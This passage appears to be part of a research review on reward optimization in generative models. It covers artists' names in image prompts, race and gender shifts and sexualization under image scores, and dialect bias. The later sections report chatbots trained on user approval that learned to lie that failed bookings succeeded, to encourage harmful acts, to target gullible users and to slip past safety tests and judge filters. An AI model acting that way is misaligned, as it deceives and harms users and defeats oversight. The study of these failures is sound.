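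Real training does not produce exactly this ideal policy. Yun and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made Promptist repeat similar endings whatever the subject. Artists' names will spread if the favoured ending includes one, but could otherwise disappear. Two of Promptist's four printed examples end in nearly the same words, from "digital painting, artstation, concept art" to "illustration", none of them an artist's name. Hao and colleagues thought reinforcement learning could reduce one effect of the names, the example prompts' tendency to produce artwork instead of realistic photographs.

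Hao and colleagues report scores for both training stages but not how often each stage's prompts included an artist's name, so reinforcement learning may have made the names more common, less common or neither. Counting the names in both sets of prompts would show whether it increased their use.

Testing whether an optimizer could learn to add artists' names without examples would require an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and repeats the rest. Researchers would train one optimizer on the original example prompts and another on the same prompts with only the artists' names removed. They would count the names in each optimizer's output after it had learned to imitate its examples, and again after reinforcement learning. If the optimizer trained without names used none after imitation but used them often after reinforcement learning, it would have discovered the tactic.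 If only the other optimizer used names, and did so at the same rate before and after reinforcement learning, it would have inherited the tactic from its examples.

The result would depend on the language model. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and its training data may include very little about Rutkowski, so it might never generate his name, even if the name would score well. The experiment would therefore need a model trained on enough text about the artists, and would ideally test several strengths of KL penalty.

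### A genetic search that left names out

An earlier optimizer had no example prompts to imitate, and the best prompt it found named no artists. *Best Prompts for Text-to-Image Models and How to Find Them* (Pavlichenko and Ustalov, 2022) started with the 100 most popular keywords from the Stable Diffusion channel on the chat service Discord. Twenty-five of these named artists or studios, including three that mentioned Rutkowski. A genetic search then looked for the combination of up to 15 keywords that produced the most attractive pictures.

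The search started with an empty set and a set of the 15 most popular keywords. At each step, it took the two best sets, swapped a random segment between them, and switched each of the 100 keywords on or off with a probability of 1%. Paid workers, who did not see the keywords, compared pictures made with the new set to pictures made with earlier sets. In total, 12,724 workers judged 597,830 pairs. On the 60 descriptions used in the search, the winning set had an average rank of 43.6 out of a possible 56, compared with 14.25 for the 15 most popular keywords and 3.5 for no keywords. The winning set had 13 keywords, including "colorful background", "dramatic lighting" and "trending on artstation".

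The experiment does not establish that artists' names are useless to optimizers. Human votes decided which sets survived, and a learned score might have ranked others higher. The search also tried only 56 of an astronomical number of possible sets, and Pavlichenko and Ustalov warn that it could easily have stopped at a local optimum.

The starting sets matter even more. The 15 most popular keywords named no artist ("greg rutkowski" was the 17th most popular), so an artist's name could enter only through the 1% mutation. A particular name had only about a 42% chance of entering at least once over the 54 sets that followed the first two. Eight of the 13 winning keywords came from the starting set and five from mutation. If the search had drawn those five at random from the 85 keywords outside the starting set, the chance that none named an artist or studio would still have been one in six.

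The result is still some evidence, because about a dozen mutations should have introduced names, and none of those names reached the winning set. It also shows that people can strongly prefer pictures made with a set of keywords that includes no artist names.

### Names without an imitation stage

*Reward-Agnostic Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the missing ablation. Its program, RATTPO, has no imitation stage and searches for a better prompt each time a user makes a request. Google's Gemma 3, a general-purpose language model, proposes eight prompts per round for 20 rounds. A second language model reads a sample of the earlier prompts with their scores and writes a one-line hint about how to score higher.

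When Kim and colleagues used Promptist's reward and started from "playing guitar", two of the proposals still named Artgerm and WLOP. One scored 0.335, well above the original request's −0.648, but the other scored only −0.148. In another test, a Google Gemini model scored the pictures out of 100. After a few attempts at drawing a phoenix, the hint-writing model wrote that "Artgerm & Rutkowski are consistently helpful". Among the next proposals, one with Rutkowski's name scored 94.33 and one with no artist's name scored 94.00.

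The winning prompts that Kim and colleagues print do not name any artists. On Promptist's own reward, with subjects from Lexica, RATTPO averaged 0.683 and Promptist averaged 0.591. High scores therefore do not seem to require artists' names, though the printed prompts are a small sample.

Even this hardly counts as a discovery. Gemma 3 dates from 2025, its training data probably included plenty of advice about writing image prompts, and it was instructed to act as an expert in writing them. The names most likely came from human writing, as they did for Promptist, but through general training instead of a set of examples. Removing the imitation stage would not have kept them out.

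### Later optimizers

*NeuroPrompts* (Rosenman, Lal and Howard, 2023) describes a program from Intel that must include in each prompt at least one keyword from each of six categories, one of which is "artist". If the user doesn't choose an artist, the program picks from five names drawn at random from a list that includes Rutkowski, Hayao Miyazaki, Michelangelo and the toy brand Funko Pop. Because the program is instructed to include an artist, these names are not a contested shortcut that it found, though artists may object to them just as much.

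BeautifulPrompt (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), built at Alibaba, is more like Promptist. It turns "A majestic sailing ship" into a prompt that includes "by Greg Rutkowski". For most of its 143,000 training pairs, the researchers asked ChatGPT to summarize an elaborate prompt and leave out modifiers such as "by somebody". The summary became the input and the elaborate prompt became the target, so training again taught the model to put names back. Alibaba has offered the program to designers through its cloud service.

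*Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer model trained on about 104,000 of BeautifulPrompt's pairs. The model wrote eight versions of each prompt, rated the resulting pictures itself, and learned to prefer its highest-rated version to its lowest. Its prompts still mention Artgerm, Rutkowski and James Jean, a habit that passed from Stable Diffusion's users to BeautifulPrompt's examples and then to this different kind of model.

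These later systems weaken one argument for inheritance, since much more of their improvement came after imitation.

| Optimizer | Plain request | After imitation | After further optimization | Share of gain after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptist | 5.47 | 6.15 | 6.26 | 14% |
| NeuroPrompts, without required keywords | 5.64 | 6.02 | 6.22 | 34% |
| BeautifulPrompt | 5.50 | 6.03 | 6.52 | 48% |
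| Yang and colleagues | 5.50 | 5.95 | 6.59 | 59% |

The rows give average aesthetic scores, and some use different test prompts. A larger gain after imitation means optimization could have done more to change how often names appear, but the scores don't show whether it did. The example data are still the most likely source of the names in BeautifulPrompt and in Yang and colleagues' system.

Prompt optimizers can add artist names very often. Kim and colleagues print ten further comparisons between RATTPO and older optimizers, and Promptist's prompts include an artist's name in nine of them. PAG, which Yun and colleagues designed to produce more varied prompts, includes WLOP in all ten and Rutkowski in seven, even when the request is for a suitcase in front of a horse. When the request was for a punk rock frog shouting into a microphone, PAG produced a list of modifiers that included both names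 but didn't mention a frog. Kim and colleagues took the best of 16 attempts by each of these two programs, so the examples may overstate how often a typical output contains a name.

### How much the names contribute

Stable Diffusion learned from captioned pictures, so an artist's name in a prompt can specify several visual qualities at once. "Greg Rutkowski", for example, can produce dramatic light, rich colour and a polished finish. A simple formula, trained on people's ratings, calculates the aesthetic score from CLIP's numerical description of a picture. If the raters liked those qualities, pictures made with a name that produces them will score well. The score doesn't take into account whose work the image model learned that style from.

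An artist's name may contribute less to the reward than it appears to, because optimizers usually add it along with many other phrases, which may be raising the score instead. This could be tested directly by deleting only the names from a set of optimized prompts, regenerating the images and comparing the scores.

NeuroPrompts raised its average aesthetic score from 6.22 to 6.27 by requiring keywords from all six categories, one of which was the artist. The gain is a rough upper limit on the effect of requiring an artist name. It does not measure the full value of a name, because the model could already add artists without the requirement.

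*Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP to measure the similarity between pictures generated from the same prompt with and without an artist's name. A lower score means that the name changed the picture more. For SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, the average similarity was 0.57 with simple prompts and 0.74 with complex ones, so a name had less effect when the prompt contained other modifiers. Second and third names changed the picture less than the first did. The four artists in the portrait prompt from Prompt Auto-Editing may therefore have added little more than one or two would have.

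Su and colleagues found that artists' names often had "little to no effect" on the style of pictures from two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, even with simple prompts. They suggest that the developers may have filtered the training data, and note that a user might still get the style by describing it. Other developers block such requests. OpenAI, for example, designed DALL·E 3 to refuse prompts for the style of a living artist.

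Promptist's additions still help on Flux. In tests by Kim and colleagues, they raised Promptist's reward by 0.92 points with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is close to the model Promptist trained with, and by 0.58 points with a version of Flux. Picking the best of 16 attempts inflates both figures. If artists' names do almost nothing on Flux, other phrases must account for most of the gain there. An optimizer trained with an older model may therefore keep adding a living artist's name after the name has stopped being useful.

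### Why artists object

Human users often name artists too. Su and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 users' prompts to Midjourney, another image generator, and found that about a quarter named at least one artist. They also report that some art-sharing websites prohibit pictures made this way.

Rutkowski told *MIT Technology Review* in September 2022 that he feared AI pictures would soon flood the internet and leave him unable to find his own work online. The magazine reported that his name had appeared in about 93,000 Stable Diffusion prompts, compared with about 2,000 for Picasso. Unlike Picasso, Rutkowski is still working and has to compete with AI pictures for commissions. He also never agreed to let anyone train a model on his paintings.

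People who defend the practice reply that artists have always learned by imitating one another. The law partly supports them. Copyright protects particular works, and in the United States it does not cover ideas or methods, so a new picture in Rutkowski's manner does not infringe merely because it resembles his style, though it may if it reproduces a substantial part of one of his paintings. Whether a company may copy paintings to train a model is a separate question, which does not depend on whether anyone later types the painter's name.

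Even so, using an artist's name can create a legal problem that imitating the artist's style does not. *Andersen v. Stability AI* is a California lawsuit by a group of artists against the makers of several image generators. Rutkowski joined the suit in 2023. The artists allege that Midjourney's chief executive published a list of about 4,700 artists whose styles its program could imitate. They argue that the list falsely implied the artists endorsed the product. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick allowed that claim to proceed, along with claims that the companies infringed copyright. He decided only whether the allegations, if true, would support a case. The trial was later scheduled for April 2027.

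The false endorsement claim about the list concerns how Midjourney promoted its product. When Promptist adds Rutkowski's name to a prompt, however, the name is an instruction to another program, and people who see the finished picture may never learn about it. That makes false endorsement harder to argue, but it also makes it harder for artists to find out that their names were used.

The London judgment in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* covered a narrower set of questions because Getty, which licenses photographs, dropped its main claims during the trial. Those claims concerned the training of Stable Diffusion and the pictures it produced. In November 2025, the High Court rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim because the model does not store or reproduce Getty's photographs and so is not an infringing copy. Getty won a limited trademark claim because some early versions had produced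 pictures with its watermark. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point. Getty is also suing Stability AI in California, where its claims about training are not weakened, as they were in London, by a lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain.

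## Experiments with image scoring models: race, gender and sexualization

The prompt optimizers that added artists' names had mostly copied the habit from human examples. Noise optimization also raises a picture's score, but it has no examples to copy. It changes only the random noise that the image model starts from, not the prompt or the model. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used it in *Bias at the End of the Score* to study how the people in a picture change as its score rises. Some women ended up wearing less clothing, and under two of the scores most people of other races became White, although neither change was requested in any prompt.

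### How noise optimization works

Given the prompt "photo of a doctor", an image model might turn one sample of random noise into a picture of a Black woman and another into a picture of a White man. Noise optimization searches for the sample whose picture scores highest:

ε* = argmax R( G(ε, p), p ).

Here ε is the noise (a long list of random numbers), p is the prompt, G is the fixed image model and R is the reward model. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran the search with a procedure that Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ReNO*. Each step nudges the noise:

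new ε = ε + η · ∇[ K(ε) + λ · R( G(ε, p), p ) ].

∇ gives the direction in which the bracketed expression rises fastest, η sets the step size, and λ sets how much the score counts. K keeps the noise statistically ordinary, since unusual noise can produce strange pictures. K depends only on the overall magnitude of the numbers in ε, so it doesn't keep the picture close to the original.

The scores included PickScore, ImageReward and the Human Preference Score (HPS), which were trained on people's judgements of pictures, as well as CLIP and an aesthetic score. Abdel Magid and colleagues optimized one score at a time for 100 steps. Eyring and colleagues had recommended fewer than 50 steps and a mixture of scores to limit reward hacking, so the test was harsher than normal use.

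Any long optimization will change a picture somewhat, so Abdel Magid and colleagues added a baseline for comparison. The baseline, called Incompression, measures fine detail in blocks of eight by eight pixels, much as JPEG compression does, and uses no human ratings. According to the main text, it rewards fine detail, but the formula in the supplement rewards the absence of fine detail. Both versions are neutral in that neither learned from pictures of people, though either could still favour some visual features by accident.

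### Sexualization

In the first experiment, each prompt asked for a full-body photo of a man or a woman, usually doing something ordinary such as eating a pizza or walking on a sidewalk. Most prompts also named the person's race. A classifier sorted the pictures into four classes, from neutral to highly unsafe for work, and the researchers counted a picture as unsafe if its most likely class was not neutral.

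Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of unsafe pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. PickScore had the largest effect of any score, with a rise of up to 25 points on a single image model. ImageReward and the aesthetic score produced a similar gap between the sexes on one of the three image models.

The classifier might be more likely to flag a woman's body than a man's, which would exaggerate the gap. The researchers therefore also used a program that labels pixels as skin, clothing or hair, and calculated the fraction of the visible person that was bare skin below the face. Under PickScore, that fraction rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The program makes mistakes too, but its labels don't depend on anyone's view of what is indecent.

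PickScore was trained on choices that anonymous visitors to a website made between pictures generated from their own prompts. An earlier audit found child sexual abuse material in that dataset. PickScore has no term for clothing, so the visitors' tastes are a plausible source of the effect. Retraining PickScore without the sexual images would test this.

The restraint K offers little protection here. It helps to prevent garbled pictures by discouraging noise that the image model would rarely encounter. But ordinary noise can produce a sharp, well-composed picture of a woman eating pizza in her underwear, and that picture can still match the prompt.

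### Race and gender

To test whether optimization changes a person's race, Abdel Magid and colleagues needed starting pictures of people of several races, made from prompts that didn't mention race. Image models seldom produce enough variety from such prompts, so the researchers first had another model draw reference pictures from explicit prompts, such as "a Black female doctor". It drew three for every combination of four races, two genders and 15 occupations. The researchers then adjusted random noise for 400 steps so that a prompt for a doctor that didn't mention race or gender would give a picture resembling the references. They started the score optimization from that noise.

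The researchers used CLIP to assign the race labels. They took portraits of people who had reported their own race and gender, and averaged CLIP's numerical descriptions of the portraits within each of eight groups. They then gave each generated picture the label of the group whose average was most similar to the picture's own CLIP description.

Of the pictures first labelled non-White, 89.2% were labelled White after optimization with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Pictures first labelled White overwhelmingly kept that label. More than 39% of the pictures first labelled female were labelled male after optimization with ImageReward, and more than 26% with CLIP.

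The researchers also set λ to −1 to make the search minimize the score. Non-White people then mostly remained non-White, and under HPS and ImageReward some pictures of people of other races came to be labelled Black. This helps to rule out the possibility that maximizing the score turned people White only because it disturbed the starting noise. The researchers had pushed that noise a long way to produce people whom the image models rarely show, so almost any disturbance might have returned a picture to the models' usual White doctor. In that case, minimizing the score should have turned people White too.

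The direction of the effect is more certain than the percentages. CLIP supplied the race labels, guided the search for starting noise, and was one of the scores tested. HPS is a retrained version of CLIP, so a flaw in how CLIP represents race could affect several parts of the experiment. A picture near the boundary between two groups might also change label because of its lighting, with no real change in the face. The people in the printed examples do visibly change, and human raters could check how typical those examples are. The starting pictures were unusual for the models, so the 89.2% figure doesn't show how often an ordinary picture of a Black doctor would change.

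All three image models were one-step models, which produce a picture in a single pass instead of removing noise gradually. That makes noise optimization practical, but other generators might behave differently. Some evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond noise optimization. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that retraining an image model with PickScore commonly changed non-white faces into white ones.

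### Scoring matched faces

In the second half of their study, Abdel Magid and colleagues left the pictures alone and looked at the scores. They used three collections of matched pictures, in which the people differ in race or gender and the rest stays as similar as possible. This is a counterfactual audit. For each prompt they fitted the regression

score = β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender) + error.

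β₁, β₂ and β₃ should be close to zero if a score measures only picture quality, but they often were not. HPS and ImageReward gave pictures of White people the highest average rank and pictures of Asian people the lowest, even when the prompt described someone "dishonest". VQAScore, which is based on a model's answer to whether a picture matches the prompt, ranked pictures of White people highest for flattering prompts and much lower for unflattering ones.

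On average, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the widest gender gaps concerned occupations. Pictures of men tended to score higher for jobs held mostly by men, according to US labour statistics, and pictures of women for jobs held mostly by women. However, pictures of men also scored higher for a substantial number of jobs in which women are the majority, while pictures of women did not score higher for jobs dominated by men.

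Some matched pairs also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, any of which could affect a score. The occupational gaps were smaller in a collection that showed uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because these were better evidence of the job than the worker's gender was.

### How a small preference becomes a large shift

Suppose a picture of a doctor is 50 small steps away from one in which the doctor looks White, and each step raises the score very slightly. Noise optimization will take all 50 steps, because it follows any increase in the score unless a stronger effect opposes it. If the preference is consistent across pictures, it can shift nearly all the doctors toward looking White. A preference that varied from picture to picture would shift some doctors in one direction and some in another.

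The effect is easier to calculate for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the best policy multiplies each output's odds by exp(reward / penalty weight). Suppose a generator starts out showing men and women equally often, and the pictures are alike except that those of men score 0.1 points higher. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy shows men 73% of the time; with a weight of 0.02, 99%. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every output the reference model could produce keeps some probability, so the share of women never reaches zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that when rewards can only be 0 or 1, any advantage in average reward outweighs closeness to the reference if the penalty is weak enough.

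A score that reflects the makeup of a workforce can produce pictures that are far more skewed. If three-quarters of the people in a job are women, and pictures of women score a little higher as a result, a strong optimizer will show a woman nearly every time.

### Steering a video model in both directions

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, tested the link between scoring and output more directly by building reward models with opposite preferences. They assembled 2.94 million pairs of pictures in which a man and a woman of the same ethnicity did the same thing, such as baking or rowing. The prompt for each pair said only "person". They made two versions of the data, one with the man always marked as preferred and one with the woman. They trained a reward model on each version, adding the same 537,660 ordinary pairs to both, and then tuned a video model with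 each reward model. They repeated the tuning with three existing scores, including two versions of HPS.

The researchers measured the gender gap in each model's scores for still pictures as the average for men minus the average for women, in standard deviations. After tuning, they generated videos of people doing 42 activities, using prompts that named an ethnicity but no gender. They labelled the videos with three vision-language models, whose labels agreed well with human judgements of gender.

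| Reward model used for tuning | Score gap, men minus women | Videos showing men |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| Man-preferring | +1.53 | 98% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Woman-preferring | −0.74 | 65% |

(The percentages convert the balance scores that Cai and colleagues published.)

The sign of the gap predicted the direction of the shift in all five cases. Since the first and last reward models came from the same pictures with the labels reversed, this is good evidence that the scoring preference caused the change. But the size of the gap predicted the size of the shift poorly. HPSv2.1 favoured women by only a tenth of a standard deviation, yet tuning with it reduced the share of men by 29 percentage points, slightly more than tuning with the purpose-built model, whose gap was seven times as large. One possible reason is that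 Cai and colleagues measured the gaps on pictures from a different generator, and the gaps on the video model's own frames may have been different.

They also traced the preferences back to human choices, with less decisive results. In the data behind HPSv2.0, people favoured men for 18 of 26 activities. In the data behind PickScore, they favoured women for 11 of 18, which is close to an even split.

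Tuning also made the people in the videos more consistent from frame to frame. Before tuning, 88.5% of videos showed a person whose apparent gender stayed the same in every sampled frame, compared with 98.3% after tuning with HPSv2.0. Cai and colleagues worry that smoother videos make stereotypes look more natural, which makes them harder to notice.

### Bias that was already in the generator

The untuned video model showed men 90% of the time, so tuning it with the reward model that preferred men could add only eight percentage points. Most of the imbalance in the tuned model's output was already present before tuning. Cai and colleagues found slightly more women than men in a large collection of training videos showing the same activities, so they suspect that the male bias came from an earlier image model on which the video model was built.

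Image generators had demographic biases well before anyone studied their reward models. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri et al., 2022) found that an automatic classifier labeled 99% of the software developers' faces generated by Stable Diffusion as white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States. Every flight attendant the model drew looked female, although women were only a slight majority in the job. *HoloFair* (2026) found that many newer image models still have demographic biases.

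When the prompt said only "a person", about 89% of the untuned video model's output showed White people. After tuning, the figure was about 87% with HPSv2.0, 93% with HPSv2.1 and 88% with PickScore. Cai and colleagues report these results as deviations from an equal split. The deviations add up to zero only if the split covers just the groups that appeared in each model's output, and the number of groups varied between models. Tuning with either version of HPS cut it from four to two. This change in baseline makes HPSv2.1 appear to reduce the White share. Optimization changed the White majority slightly and had a larger effect on the variety among everyone else. An auditor who saw only the tuned models' videos could easily blame tuning for a majority that was already there.

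This racial effect is much weaker than the one Abdel Magid and colleagues found, partly because they deliberately started with non-White people, which gave the optimizer something to change. Racial bias in the scores may also depend on the type of picture. In Cai and colleagues' scoring test, which used scenes of people doing things, neither version of HPS favoured White people.

A generator's bias cannot always be separated from an optimizer's, because developers also use learned scores to filter the pictures they train generators on. Some of the bias in an untuned model may come from that filtering.

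### Dialect in text reward models

Reward models for text can have similar preferences. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers took prompts with a preferred and a rejected reply, translated the prompts and replies into the dialect by rule, and checked whether each model still scored the preferred reply higher. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. When a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal above a reply that gave the PIN away, but it reversed that ranking in the dialect version.

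All 17 reward models scored mainstream English texts higher than their machine translations into African American Language. The translation may partly explain this, since speakers of the dialect had rated texts from one of the translation tools as only moderately natural. On pairs written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no clear difference. Those texts were mostly social media posts scored without a prompt, whereas reward models normally score responses to prompts. The evidence that the models are less accurate on translated text is stronger than the evidence that they generally score the dialect lower.

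Mire and colleagues tested only scoring, so their results can't show whether optimization amplifies the bias. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, by several methods. One run used a reward model that had favoured mainstream English in both kinds of text in Mire and colleagues' tests. Before and after training, they gave the language model posts in each dialect and measured which personality traits and occupations it associated with the writer. These associations changed only marginally.

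That is some evidence against strong amplification, but training was short and updated only a small set of added parameters. The experiment also measured stereotypes about people who use the dialect, whereas the scoring bias would act most directly on the language model's own writing. A closer test would count features of African American Language in the model's replies before and after training. If the model rarely used those features before training, optimization could not reduce them much.

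## Experiments with language models trained for approval: flattery, deception and manipulation

Unlike an image generator, a language model that talks to people can often raise its score by changing what they believe. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) reported an early case. They trained a small program at Facebook to divide books, hats and balls with a partner by exchanging messages. Each item was worth a different number of points to each side, and neither side could see the other's values.

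The program first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It then practised against a fixed copy of itself, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for the points it won. Some versions also planned each reply by simulating the rest of the conversation. The researchers found cases in which a program asked for items that were worthless to it so that it could later give them up as a "compromise". They describe the people in the example data as generally honest, and say that the programs learned to deceive without being designed to. But they don't report how often the programs used the tactic before and after reinforcement learning, so some of the bluffing may have come from the people the programs imitated.

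Adding reinforcement learning and planning raised the average score against the imitation program from 5.4 to 8.3 points out of 10, but it didn't raise the score against people, which averaged 4.6, compared with 4.7 for imitation alone. The version with both additions scored higher than imitation alone when the two sides reached a deal, but it reached deals with people only 57.2% of the time, compared with 76.5% for imitation alone.

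### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

Chatbot companies can collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks for free, so they have a good reason to train on them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated what could happen if a company did so repeatedly. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot from Meta with 8 billion parameters and some safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked with users played by a language model, which rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. The researchers then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make the chatbot more likely to write replies like those that earned a thumbs up and less likely to write ones like those that earned a thumbs down. The rounds continued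 until the ratings stopped rising.

The researchers tried this in four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as drink, steal or hit someone, and gave high ratings to replies that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them. When a pharmacist with a lottery habit proposed selling medicine from work to buy tickets, the chatbot called the plan clever and told her to watch the inventory.

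In the second setting, the chatbot had a tool for booking flights, hotels, restaurants and events, but the tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error, and they tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. At other times it questioned whether the user should book at all, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

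In the third setting, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking or online gambling. Those who took the risk had a good experience in the simulation, which could raise their later ratings of the chatbot. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that rewarding harmful choices this way is unrealistic. In the last setting, users asked political questions that revealed their own views. The chatbot often flattered them even before training, and afterwards it agreed with the most extreme opinions.

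The chatbot already had a habit of political flattery, which training strengthened. In the therapy and booking settings, it had behaved well almost all the time before training. It trained only on its own replies, and nobody gave it examples of lying or encouraging theft, so the optimizer must have started with rare or mild versions of these tactics, which it made common in a few rounds.

The same behaviours appeared when the researchers trained Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so the result is not specific to one model. But all of these models are small and old compared with the commercial chatbots of 2026.

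### Targeting 2% of users

Many people would be angry at a therapy chatbot that told them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with some "gameable" users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and others who rewarded sound advice.

Suppose a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by g and lowers anyone else's by l, and that a share q of users are gameable. A chatbot that can't tell users apart gains from harmful replies only if

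q · g > (1 − q) · l.

With q at 2%, a chatbot that can't tell gameable users from others gains only if g is more than 49 times as large as l. But a chatbot that can tell them apart gains whenever g is positive, however small q is.

In one experiment, a chatbot trained for approval received notes about each user's character, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. With only 2% of users gameable, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the others appropriate advice.

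The chatbot also learned to identify gameable users from notes that did not mention gullibility. In that run, which had equal numbers of both kinds of user, it relied on favourite colours, because gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. In a further run, neither the notes nor the opening messages distinguished the users, so the chatbot had to judge them by how they continued the conversation. This made its targeting less accurate. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the others, who had never rewarded the behaviour.

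### Tests and safeguards

Standard safety tests revealed little wrong with these chatbots. Williams and colleagues used two public tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. One adds a remark such as "I think the answer is…" to a quiz question and measures how much the model's accuracy changes. The other checks whether a model is kinder about a poem or an argument when users say they wrote it. The researchers also used a toxicity test, in which the model completes unfinished sentences. Scores often barely differed from the original chatbot's, even when every user in training was gameable, and the differences disappeared when only 2% were.

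The harmful habits probably didn't show up in the tests because the tests measure something else. A quiz question contains no sign that the user is vulnerable, and the chatbot has nothing to gain by encouraging anyone. A less likely explanation is that the habits were too narrow to appear outside training. This can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbot trained on risky choices also lied about bookings, a task it had never practised.

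The researchers tried two safeguards during training. The first was to mix in conversations from public safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests. An engineer who relied on those tests would have thought the safeguard worked.

The second safeguard used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could train on them. This often reduced the harm, though none of the four versions the researchers tried was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming success and learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge had difficulty detecting this, even though its instructions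 explained that users couldn't see the error.

Filtering did not change the users' ratings, so admitting the error still earned a low rating and the optimizer favoured other responses that passed the judge. In the therapy and political settings, the judge filtered more effectively and the remaining conversations were much milder, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from these borderline cases.

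### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou simulated audiences by telling a language model to play a character and choose the product, election candidate or social media post that the character preferred. Unlike Williams and colleagues, they did not instruct their simulated audiences to reward bad behaviour.

The experiments used two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 1,024 products, candidates' biographies or news articles, each model wrote two texts, and 20 simulated people chose between them. In rejection fine-tuning, the model then trained on the text the majority preferred. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the thoughts each person had expressed about the two texts. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked texts about 1,024 new items for five kinds of misbehaviour.

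| Share of texts with the behaviour | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
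| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The same training made both models' posts more popular with simulated readers, but Llama's disinformation rate fell. Readers slightly preferred Llama's new posts, in 52.4% of comparisons.

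The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look more consistent than the results do. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from Llama trained with text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Qwen's largest rise in misrepresentation, from about 9 sales pitches to 15, came with almost no gain in sales, with the trained model's pitches winning 50.1% of comparisons.

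The definition of disinformation is also crude. GPT-4o flagged any number or quantitative claim that was missing from the source text. It would count a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. It would also count a correct number that the model had added, but not an invented story without figures.

The results for misrepresentation and populist language are more convincing because they are consistent. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second kind of simulated audience, and both behaviours increased in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience, though most of the increases were small.

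### How far simulated users can stand in for people

Some of the other results changed with the simulated audience. The original audience was made up of characters with short biographies, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. The second had only demographic profiles, such as a 27-year-old man with a low income who lives in a city. With the second audience, the average change in election disinformation was zero, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Since a different simulated audience can remove an effect, real readers might too. They can look up a claim, and they may punish a writer they catch inventing things.

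Simulated shoppers closely predicted how often people would prefer the trained Llama's sales pitches. The simulated shoppers preferred them in 55.9% of comparisons, and real people did in 56.2%. However, the 925 human choices came from 38 people looking at 49 pairs of descriptions, so they are not 925 independent observations.

The thumbs-up experiments depend less on realism because their main result is conditional. They show that an optimizer can find and exploit users who would reward a chatbot for supporting a drug habit, if those users make up 2% of the population and leave clues about who they are. The researchers set the number of such users in advance, so the experiments can't show how common they are. A reader who believes that such people exist still has reason to take the result seriously.

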